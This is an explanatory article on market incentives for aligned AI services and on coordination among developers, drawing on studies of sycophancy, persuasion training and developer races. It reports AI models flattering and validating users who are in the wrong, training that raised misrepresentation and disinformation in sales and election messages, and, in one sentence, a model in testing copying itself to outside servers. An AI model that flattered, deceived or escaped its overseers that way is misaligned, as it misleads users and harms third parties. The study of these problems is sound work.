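# Market incentives for aligned AI services and coordination among AI developers

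## Why a market may supply too little alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to, including in situations their makers did not foresee. The most capable systems come from a small number of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train large models and sell access to them. A model's alignment depends partly on what researchers know how to do and partly on the developer's safety effort, meaning the money and time it spends, and the speed it gives up, to make its models aligned and secure. Safety effort competes with other uses of a company's resources, so economists, lawyers and AI researchers have asked whether aligned behaviour is profitable for the companies that sell AI, which laws or contracts could make it more so, and whether rival developers can hold back together when each would gain by racing ahead.

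In most industries, the market alone gives manufacturers some incentive to make their products safe, because buyers who know that a product is dangerous refuse it or pay less for it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They concluded that the same incentives exist for AI but appear weaker than in other industries.

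### Whose interests an aligned service serves

An aligned AI service is one that serves its user's real interests without harming others. Developers' published rules for their models contain both requirements. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions" rather than pleasing them, and asks the models to balance it against avoiding broader harms. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes both requirements in its three goals: empowering the people who use and build on its models, preventing serious harm "to users or others", and keeping the company's licence to operate.

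A service can be aligned in one respect and misaligned in another. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties (the AI system, its user, its developer and society), so a system can be misaligned if it favours the user or the developer at society's expense. For example, an assistant that drafts a convincing fake invoice for a fraudster does what its user wants but harms others. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) draws attention to systems that advance the developer's interests at the user's expense. An assistant would do this if its developer tuned it to keep subscribers chatting after they had got what they came for. OpenAI has publicly committed to avoiding this, saying it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site.

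Developers have a weaker commercial incentive to protect bystanders than users, because bystanders don't pay them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sorts AI accidents by whether the victim is a customer. A consumer who follows a chatbot's faulty advice can switch to another provider, and so can a firm whose systems go down because a coding agent it bought introduced a bug. Victims who aren't customers can't respond this way. They include an author whose copyrighted text a model reproduces and the victims of a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits cybercrimes.

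Harm to customers reduces sales, which gives developers a reason to prevent it. Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, argued in 2025 that language models' tendency to state invented claims as fact was slowing their adoption in areas such as core financial work, and that a firm that fixed this would gain a large advantage. Work to prevent rare catastrophes earns no comparable reward, because buyers see little difference between models when one is slightly less likely to cause a disaster that has never happened. As evidence of neglect, Trout points to reports of hurried tests for dangerous capabilities and to a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey is modest evidence, since it shows that experts perceive a shortfall but not how large the shortfall is.

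### What the price leaves out

An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction that the price doesn't reflect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that lets people make intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The user gets the image, the developer gets paid, and the victim suffers psychological and social harm. Better-informed buyers would not prevent this harm, because the buyer wants the image.

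Askell and colleagues give the example of software that scores the risk posed by defendants before trial. Its biases are more likely to hurt the accused than the institutions that buy it. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, spread so widely that it would be hard to hold any one company responsible, and some fall on future generations. Microsoft warned that others could use facial recognition to violate privacy or suppress political speech, and asked for regulation that would require companies to invest in safeguards. Without liability or regulation, those safeguards might cost a company more than they brought in.

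Developers also put one another at risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a "hazard externality". Each developer gains from building a powerful system sooner, but a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all of them have at stake. With three equal developers, each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds. A common speed limit could correct this, but a limit chosen to maximise the developers' joint payoff would still leave out consumers' gains and everyone else's losses.

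Buyers cannot reward quality they cannot see. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot check directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating incorrect beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice, but they scored about the same as more reliable models on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. A customer might never notice these errors, though the warmth would be obvious at once.

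Trout is more optimistic about ordinary consumers, because public rankings show how often models fabricate facts and reviewers document coding failures. Trout makes exceptions for data collection and for chatbots that slowly reinforce a user's delusions, and thinks business customers are in a worse position because the effects of deploying a system across a company are hard to foresee. The warmth study suggests that the exceptions are broader, because test scores did not distinguish the worse models from the better ones.

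Developers have information that would help buyers judge how well a model is aligned, including what safety problems arose in development and how the model performed in internal tests. They keep much of this private, some of it to protect intellectual property or security. Developers' own knowledge is also limited because neural networks are hard to interpret, and an overconfident company will underinvest in alignment without meaning to. Buyers can partly make up for missing information by relying on reputation. But where customers know the industry's reputation better than any one firm's, a careless developer can benefit from trust that careful ones have earned.

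A firm that pays for safety research does not receive all of the benefit, because rivals can use the ideas without paying for the research. Economists call this a spillover. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, appeared in a 2017 paper. Firms have refined it extensively since, and it remains central to the leading models. Trout expects the resulting shortage of research to be worst for exploratory work, which a firm must pay for early and which costs about the same however many customers the firm ends up serving. When more firms divide the market, each has fewer sales from which to recover that cost.

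Value can also leak down the supply chain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that sells one language model to several competing firms, for instance travel agencies that want a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency's cost per sale is

*a* + *b* / *N*<sup>*β*</sup>

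where *N* is the effective number of examples used in safety training, *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training, *b* sets the size of the avoidable accident cost, and *β* measures how quickly more examples reduce it. The model's supplier moves first and decides how much safety training to do. The agencies then bargain with it over fees, add safety training of their own, and compete for customers. By the time bargaining starts the supplier has already spent its money, and it must split the gains with the agencies, so it may invest less than its training is worth.

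The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because they compete with each other and an agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes takes customers from its rivals. This counts against the idea that competition always erodes safety. But the result applies to everyday errors whose cost falls on the firm using the chatbot, and Tsoy does not consider catastrophic risks.

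### When safety effort pays

For a company that cares only about profit, all of this comes down to one comparison. An additional piece of safety effort pays when:

**added revenue + avoided liability + avoided fines + saved insurance cost > cost of the effort + revenue lost to delay**

Added revenue comes from buyers who pay more or stay longer because the service is better aligned, and from sales the company would otherwise have lost to a damaged reputation. Avoided liability is compensation the company would otherwise have owed. If an insurer would have paid it, the saving appears in the premium instead and should not be counted twice. The cost of the effort covers testing, data and research. Askell and colleagues also include limits on performance, such as a cap on a self-driving car's speed, and revenue forgone from products a company declines to build.

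A developer may skip testing that would benefit society. Suppose three more months of testing would cost a developer $30 million, plus $50 million in lost revenue. The developer expects the testing to bring in $40 million in extra sales and avoid $15 million in claims, fines and premiums. Because the $55 million benefit is less than the $80 million cost, it releases the model early. But if the testing would also have prevented $60 million of harm to outsiders that the developer would never have to pay for, the total benefit would have been $115 million, and the testing would have been worth doing for society. The case for testing is even stronger if much of the lost revenue would have gone to a competitor, because that revenue is a loss to the developer but largely a transfer from society's point of view.

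Because of externalities, the developer's calculation leaves out the $60 million. Hidden quality reduces the $40 million, because buyers will not pay extra for safety they cannot detect, and rivals capture part of the return on research through spillovers. A policy meant to make alignment profitable has to raise a term on the left of the inequality or lower one on the right.

This picture may be too gloomy because it assumes that companies care only about profit and lose a lot by delaying. Many people who work at companies care what their products do. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case, and warn that describing companies this way can help to make it true. Companies may also lose little by delaying, since late entrants can learn from the pioneer's research and face clearer regulation. In some industries, these advantages outweigh those of being first.

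### Two developers, careful or careless

The revenue a developer loses by delaying a release depends on what other developers do. A developer that alone spends three more months on testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, a danger the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes, but nobody falls behind if every developer does the same. Each developer's best choice may therefore depend on its rivals' choices, and game theory is the standard tool for such situations. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own, even though the outcome may not be good for anyone.

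Suppose two developers, A and B, can each be careful or careless. Each cell below lists A's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A careless** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 4 from carelessness. If B is careless, A gets 0 from care and 1 from carelessness. A therefore gets 1 more from carelessness whatever B does, and the same holds for B. The only equilibrium is for both to be careless and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. A promise from B to be careful does not help, because A's best response is to be careless even if B keeps it.

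| Stag hunt | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A careless** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The second game, the stag hunt, takes its name from a story by Rousseau, which *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) retells. Hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a passing hare. A developer that is careless while the other is careful now gets 3, less than the 4 it gets when both are careful, so neither wants to cheat a partner it trusts. The only remaining reason to cheat is fear that the partner will, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma players also defect out of greed.

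The stag hunt has two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice. In one both are careful, and in the other both are careless. Ending up in the worse one is usually called a coordination failure, the term used in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016). Which equilibrium results depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. Care gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, and carelessness gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Care is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful will therefore still be careless.

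Askell and colleagues state the general rule behind this calculation and draw from it five factors that favour cooperation: greater trust (a higher *p*), a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from being careless alone, and a worse outcome when both are careless. In the stag hunt above, shifting any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction that favours cooperation lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half.

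The remedy depends on which game the developers are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs have to change. For example, a penalty of 2 for carelessness, whatever the other developer does, would cut the careless payoffs from 4 and 1 to 2 and −1, making care the better choice in every case. In a stag hunt, also called an assurance game, the payoffs can stay as they are if each developer has good enough evidence that the other is being careful. Askell and colleagues observe that anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse. Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt is therefore the more dangerous error, because it leaves the public relying on pledges that each developer has a reason to break. The opposite mistake wastes effort on penalties when open inspection might have been enough.

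Both tables count only the developers' payoffs. A price war between sellers can have the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, and customers benefit from it, so cooperation among rivals is not good in itself. Real companies may also differ in how careful they are and disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement. The game may also change as the technology does. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, both racing and restraint are equilibria when the risk is intermediate, and restraint is the only equilibrium when the risk is high.

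## What buyers of AI services reward

The payoffs in those games come largely from revenue, which depends on what customers like. If customers left providers whose models misled them, the threat of losing sales would give providers some incentive to be careful about alignment. But if customers prefer a model that misleads them pleasantly, a provider that refuses to offer one will lose customers to a provider that does.

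Researchers have tested this mostly by studying sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts support. Sycophancy is a useful test because it usually harms the buyer. If buyers' choices don't discourage a fault that hurts the buyers themselves, they are unlikely to discourage one that hurts only other people.

### People trust a model that takes their side

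Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 leading models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts (such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work), and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong.

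On the requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts and sided with 51% of the Reddit posters. The headline figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, averaged over the advice requests and the Reddit posts, because the human rate on the Reddit posts is zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The human rate is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts, so the 51% measures how often models miss a clear verdict, not how they compare with people on disputes in general.

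The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, registering the analysis plans in advance. In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight rounds of live chat. Half the models affirmed what the person had done and half disapproved.

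In the live chats, people who talked to the affirming model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects in the imagined disputes were roughly twice as large. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the affirming one. Affirmation therefore also harms people other than the customer, such as a friend or partner who never gets an apology.

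People nevertheless preferred the affirming model. They rated its answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. They also didn't recognise that it was affirming them, and rated the two kinds of model as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. One reason may be that the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When asked about a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model replied in measured, academic language that he seemed to want to understand the relationship apart from money.

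Cheng and colleagues concluded that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their evidence supports this conclusion for personal advice, with two reservations. First, the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so participants may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking flattery. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as agreement. Second, participants who said they would return might not do so. Someone who follows flattering advice and loses a friend over it might think less of the adviser a month later.

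### Extra flattery does not sell

A second experiment suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that social scientists often study. The decisions included dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone or chatted for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The baseline chatbot imitated the usual manner of products like ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions plus a line telling it to help people feel confident in their initial leaning.

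The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning. The extra instruction raised that share to 77%. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales and chose whether to use the same one or a different one in a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone a small reason to answer honestly.

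The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower on usefulness and 0.03 lower on enjoyment, and people chose to keep it 1.5 percentage points less often, against an average of 65%. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. Extra flattery clearly didn't benefit the seller, though the evidence is too weak to say that users punish it. The researchers also varied which OpenAI model ran the chatbot, and a better model did benefit the seller. Participants rated the newer GPT-5.2 as more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points and chose to keep it over 5 percentage points more often.

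The baseline chatbot also helped people decide. It reduced errors on questions with a correct answer, and it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The gap between the two groups' average choices was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than when people decided alone, with each group moving about half that distance. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI would instead push people further in the direction they already leaned. The more sycophantic version had no detectable effect on leanings in either direction, so the extra agreement removed most of the ordinary chatbot's moderating influence.

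The studies differ in almost every respect that matters to a seller:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Disputes with another person, imagined or real | 30 economic and social decisions, many with money at stake |
| **Comparison** | An affirming model against a disapproving one | A very sycophantic chatbot against a mildly sycophantic one, with a no-chat group for effects on decisions |
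| **Measure of demand** | Stated intention to return | Ratings, and a choice of chatbot that occasionally took effect |
| **Result** | 13% higher intention to return to the affirming model | 1.5 points less reuse of the more sycophantic chatbot |
| **Lesson for a seller** | Blunt disapproval costs customers | Flattery beyond the usual level wins none |

The results are compatible if demand rises as a model moves from disapproval to moderate agreement and then levels off. Providers would then have good reason to avoid bluntness but no reason to go beyond moderate agreement, and the market would settle on mildly sycophantic services. This matches what Conlon and Schwardmann found when they sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but most were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and sycophancy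 showed no clear upward trend after 2024.

The difference in task may matter just as much. Many of the economic decisions paid a bonus for a good answer, so a counterargument could earn people money, but they get no bonus for hearing that they were wrong in a personal dispute. Conlon and Schwardmann think sycophancy could have stronger effects in matters closer to a person's identity. An experiment on personal disputes would separate the two explanations if it varied agreement from neutral upwards and let people choose repeatedly which model to keep.

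In more personal conversations, buyers do seem to reward sycophancy, though less than substance. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people in 52 countries talked to four versions of a language model about their values, controversial subjects, their emotional wellbeing and anything else they liked. The researchers had trained two versions on people's earlier ratings of AI answers. These two were more sycophantic than the original model, more inclined to act like a friend, and more specific in their answers. Participants said they would pay $0.33 to $0.43 more a week for them.

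Those bids were hypothetical and covered all the traits together, so they don't show how much customers would pay for sycophancy alone. The ratings allow a rough separation of the traits. With answer length and the other measured traits held constant, one extra point of specificity on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100, and one extra point of sycophancy with a rating 2.3 points higher. A provider that trains on customers' approval will tend to get both traits, because customers reward both.

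### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version began validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI scores a model's answers with a set of reward signals during reinforcement learning, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

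Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' unease and released the update. The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April the company was concerned enough to change the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

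OpenAI withdrew the product within days, even though customers had approved of it. The company attributes the decision to early usage and internal signals and does not mention losing subscribers. Fear for its reputation, which is also a market incentive, may still have played a part. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good, and has promised to add tests for sycophancy.

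Some customers had become attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company restored it within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it back. They got the ordinary GPT-4o, not the withdrawn April update, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes even the ordinary model's style as people-pleasing. When OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, users protested again, partly because they found its replacement cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

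By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. That suggests the preference for it was intense but not widespread. The figure probably understates the model's appeal, though, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, who had to select it in place of the default.

It is also unclear how much of the demand was for sycophancy. Many of the users wanted warmth, and OpenAI now lets people adjust the model's warmth, enthusiasm and general tone. A model can in principle be warm and still disagree. When Cheng and colleagues presented the same advice in friendly and machine-like styles, the style made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right. But warmth and sycophancy can be hard to separate in practice, since the warmth training described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also made models more likely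 to validate false beliefs.

### Training a model to win customers

A business that buys AI may want it to persuade other people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training a model purely to win over an audience. The title refers to an essay about competitions in which everyone sacrifices something they value to keep up.

Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from real Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models' instructions were to stay truthful and keep to the source material.

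For each item, the model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people with different life stories, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each read both, wrote down their thoughts and picked the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the results in two ways.

The simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the message that most of the audience preferred, discards the other, and trains the model to produce more like the winner. If *a* is the source item, *m*\* is the winning message and *π* is the probability the model assigns to a text, training minimises the average of

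−log *π*(*m*\* | *a*)

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought. With *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> as the two messages and *t*<sub>*i*</sub> as the written thoughts of person *i*, it minimises the average of

−log *π*(*m*\* | *a*) − *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *π*(*t*<sub>*i*</sub> | *a*, *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub>)

The sum runs over all 20 people, and *λ* controls how much their comments count. El and Zou set it to 1. The comments add information that votes lack, such as which part of a pitch a shopper found convincing. Neither formula has a term for truth, so when a false detail wins votes, training reinforces it along with the rest of the message.

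Training generally made the messages more popular. After text feedback, for example, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. El and Zou then had a larger model, GPT-4o, check every message for problems. Human labels agreed with the checker on 88 of 100 sampled messages. These are the rates before training and after text feedback:

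| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Relative change | Llama before | Llama after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | +12% | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16% | 0.98% | 1.37% | +40% |
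| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but the relative changes make some of the increases look larger than they are. Qwen's 189% rise in social media disinformation amounts to about three more posts with disinformation in every hundred, though the increase was nearly the same size each time the researchers ran the checker. The evidence for Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation is much weaker. The rise amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024, and in two of the three checker runs the rate was the same before and after training. Winning an audience doesn't always require lying, since Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

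The results also depended on the type of audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with short demographic profiles, on average populist rhetoric and sales misrepresentation still rose, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people also preferred the trained messages, at least in sales. They picked the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 pairs (56%), close to the simulated result. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that people would keep preferring a seller who invents details, because a shopper who receives a phone case in the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication in ways that a simulated audience doesn't.

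Kirk and colleagues give another reason for caution about simulated audiences. Their simulated users ranked the four models in nearly the same order of popularity as real people did. But the simulated users correctly predicted a particular person's favourite only 40% of the time after reading that person's conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. Simulation seems good enough to find which style of message people prefer on average, but much less reliable for predicting who would object to it.

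The experiment is worrying for alignment because the business paying for the sales model gets more sales and the developer gets a satisfied customer, even though the model makes a false claim to the shopper. Developers can refuse to take part. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task through the company's service, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

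### Trust and market share

If buyers rewarded trustworthy providers, the most trusted provider might be expected to have the most customers. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. (This is Jennifer Zou, not the James Zou who co-wrote *Moloch's Bargain*.) The survey gives these figures for the four largest assistants:

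| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Users on a paid plan | Paid plans bought personally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 18% | 66% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 34% | 67% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 28% | 28% |

Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT on trust, 59% placed Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant of about eight times as many people as Claude. This is partly because trust in Claude seems to depend on using it. Of those who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figure among non-users was 54%. A provider that earns trust mainly through use can't easily win new customers with it, because they haven't yet used the product. The gap between Claude's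 users and non-users may also arise because people who already trust Claude are more likely to try it.

Users who switch to a rival assistant also leave behind much of what they have built up with the old one, including saved preferences, files and past conversations. They may therefore stay even if they believe another provider is better, which weakens the pressure that the threat of leaving is supposed to put on providers.

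Zou also estimated what people would pay for better treatment of their data. Each participant made six choices between hypothetical plans that differed in monthly price and in whether humans might review conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. From these choices, Zou calculated that people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to avoid training on their conversations. For highly sensitive tasks, the first figure rose to $15.24.

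The figure for sponsored answers is the most relevant to alignment, because an assistant that recommends whatever an advertiser has paid for serves someone other than its user. People apparently dislike this enough to pay to avoid it. But the choices were hypothetical, and the calculation left out the option of taking neither plan, so $11.20 is better read as a measure of relative importance than as a price a company could charge. More than 80% of users expressed concern about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou works for a private company, Profound, so it would be useful for researchers with no commercial interest in the market to repeat the survey.

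### What business customers require

Companies could be more demanding buyers than individuals. They spend more, can test a model before committing to it, and can write conditions into a contract. They also buy for many people who have no say in the choice. According to Zou, 72% of paid Copilot plans come from an employer or school.

There is little public evidence about the safety conditions that business customers set. Contracts are usually private, so customers may set conditions that outsiders can't see. Stronger evidence would be tenders that score suppliers on how often their models deceive or flatter, contracts that let a customer leave after a safety failure, or higher prices for models that pass independent tests.

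Continuity is the requirement that shows most clearly in public. A business that has built procedures around a model's behaviour has good reason to want that behaviour to stay the same. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations whose work depends on an older model can keep using some of these models for a limited transition period. When OpenAI retired several models in February 2026, enterprise customers kept access to the GPT-5 models for six days longer, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

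Predictability is part of what makes a service reliable, but it can work against alignment. A customer who wants nothing to change will want to keep an old model's faults as well as its strengths, and may resist an update that makes the model more honest if the update also breaks a working process.

Companies have a direct interest in preventing errors that embarrass them or cost them money. Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbots covers errors of this kind, and Trout believed such errors were slowing adoption in finance. Companies have less interest in correcting an AI system's fault when it helps them. A retailer whose AI sales assistant exaggerates a little may notice only that sales have risen, until a regulator or an angry customer contacts it.

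### Which kinds of alignment buyers can see and pay for

Buyers are most willing to pay for alignment when they experience it as competence. Programmers quickly find out whether a coding assistant did what they asked, because they can see whether the program works. Zou found that Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, despite its 7% share of users overall. Quality probably explains part of that gap, though habit and the kind of people who choose Claude may also contribute. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people were keener to consult AI on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones. On tasks with a correct answer, a developer can expect to gain customers by making its model follow instructions accurately, so it has a reason to do this even if no law requires it.

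Customers can read a company's promises about data, such as that no human will review a conversation, and decide what they are worth, but can't check whether the company keeps them. Many customers don't read these promises. About 60% of the users in Zou's survey didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who knew used more privacy tools, and knowing made a bigger difference than a one-point increase in concern on a five-point scale. Clearer disclosure might therefore raise demand for privacy without changing anyone's preferences.

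Honest disagreement is harder to sell. Users enjoy a sympathetic answer at the time and can't easily tell that it is one-sided. Buyers may notice the pattern after months of use, or hear about it when a case as blatant as the April 2025 update becomes public, but mild sycophancy is hard to notice. Theory suggests that competition between providers can help users even when no provider is fully aligned with them, but not if users reward every provider for the same fault.

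Protection for third parties is the hardest to sell. An honest customer might prefer a provider that refuses to write fake invoices for fraudsters, but to choose it, they would have to care enough about strangers to pay more or put up with more refusals. They would also need a way to know which provider is stricter.

Certification by an independent body could help with qualities that buyers want but can't see, such as secure handling of data or a low rate of invented facts. It would do much less about behaviour that buyers can see and like, such as a model agreeing with them when they are wrong. Certifying that a model corrects its users might even put some customers off.

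## How competition between misaligned providers can help users

A buyer who can't find a fully aligned provider may still get good advice if the available providers are misaligned in different ways. Courts similarly rely on a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who aren't neutral, but who each have a reason to bring out facts the other would rather leave unmentioned. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) modelled this idea mathematically in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* and proved that, under certain conditions, a user who deals with several misaligned providers does almost as well as they would with a single perfectly aligned provider.

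### The convex hull condition

The model has one user and several providers. The user must choose an action, such as which drug to prescribe, and the best choice depends on facts the user doesn't fully know. The providers' AI models have useful information, but each provider has its own preferences about what the user does. The game runs as follows:

1. Every provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will reply at any point in any conversation. This step represents training a model and releasing it.
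2. The user learns how each model behaves and decides how to question them.
3. The user talks to the models, updates their beliefs and takes the action that now looks best.
4. The user and the providers receive payoffs that depend only on the action and the facts.

The providers compete to influence what the user does, not on price or for subscriptions. Even a provider the user ignores gains or loses from the user's choice.

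The main assumption, the convex hull condition, is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's goals. (The convex hull of a set of points is everything that weighted averages of them can produce.) For every action *a* and every state of the facts *y*,

−*ε* ≤ *u*(*a*, *y*) − (*w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub>(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*U*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*, *y*) + *c*) ≤ *ε*

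The user's utility, *u*, measures how good the outcome is for the user, from 0 to 1. *U*<sub>1</sub> to *U*<sub>*k*</sub> are the utilities of the *k* providers on the same scale. The weights *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>*k*</sub> are nonnegative and add up to 1. The constant *c* shifts the whole weighted average up or down without changing which action is best. The alignment error *ε* is the largest remaining gap between *u* and the shifted average. Nobody in the market has to know the weights, and every provider can be far from the user's goals as long as some weighted average of them is close.

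### Two drug makers

Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with medical models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose a doctor chooses between drug A and drug B, and each drug's maker offers a model that knows which is better for the patient. The doctor cares only about the patient. These illustrative numbers show how much each party values each outcome:

| Better drug | Doctor prescribes | Value to patient | Utility of A's maker | Utility of B's maker | Average of the makers |
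|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A | B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

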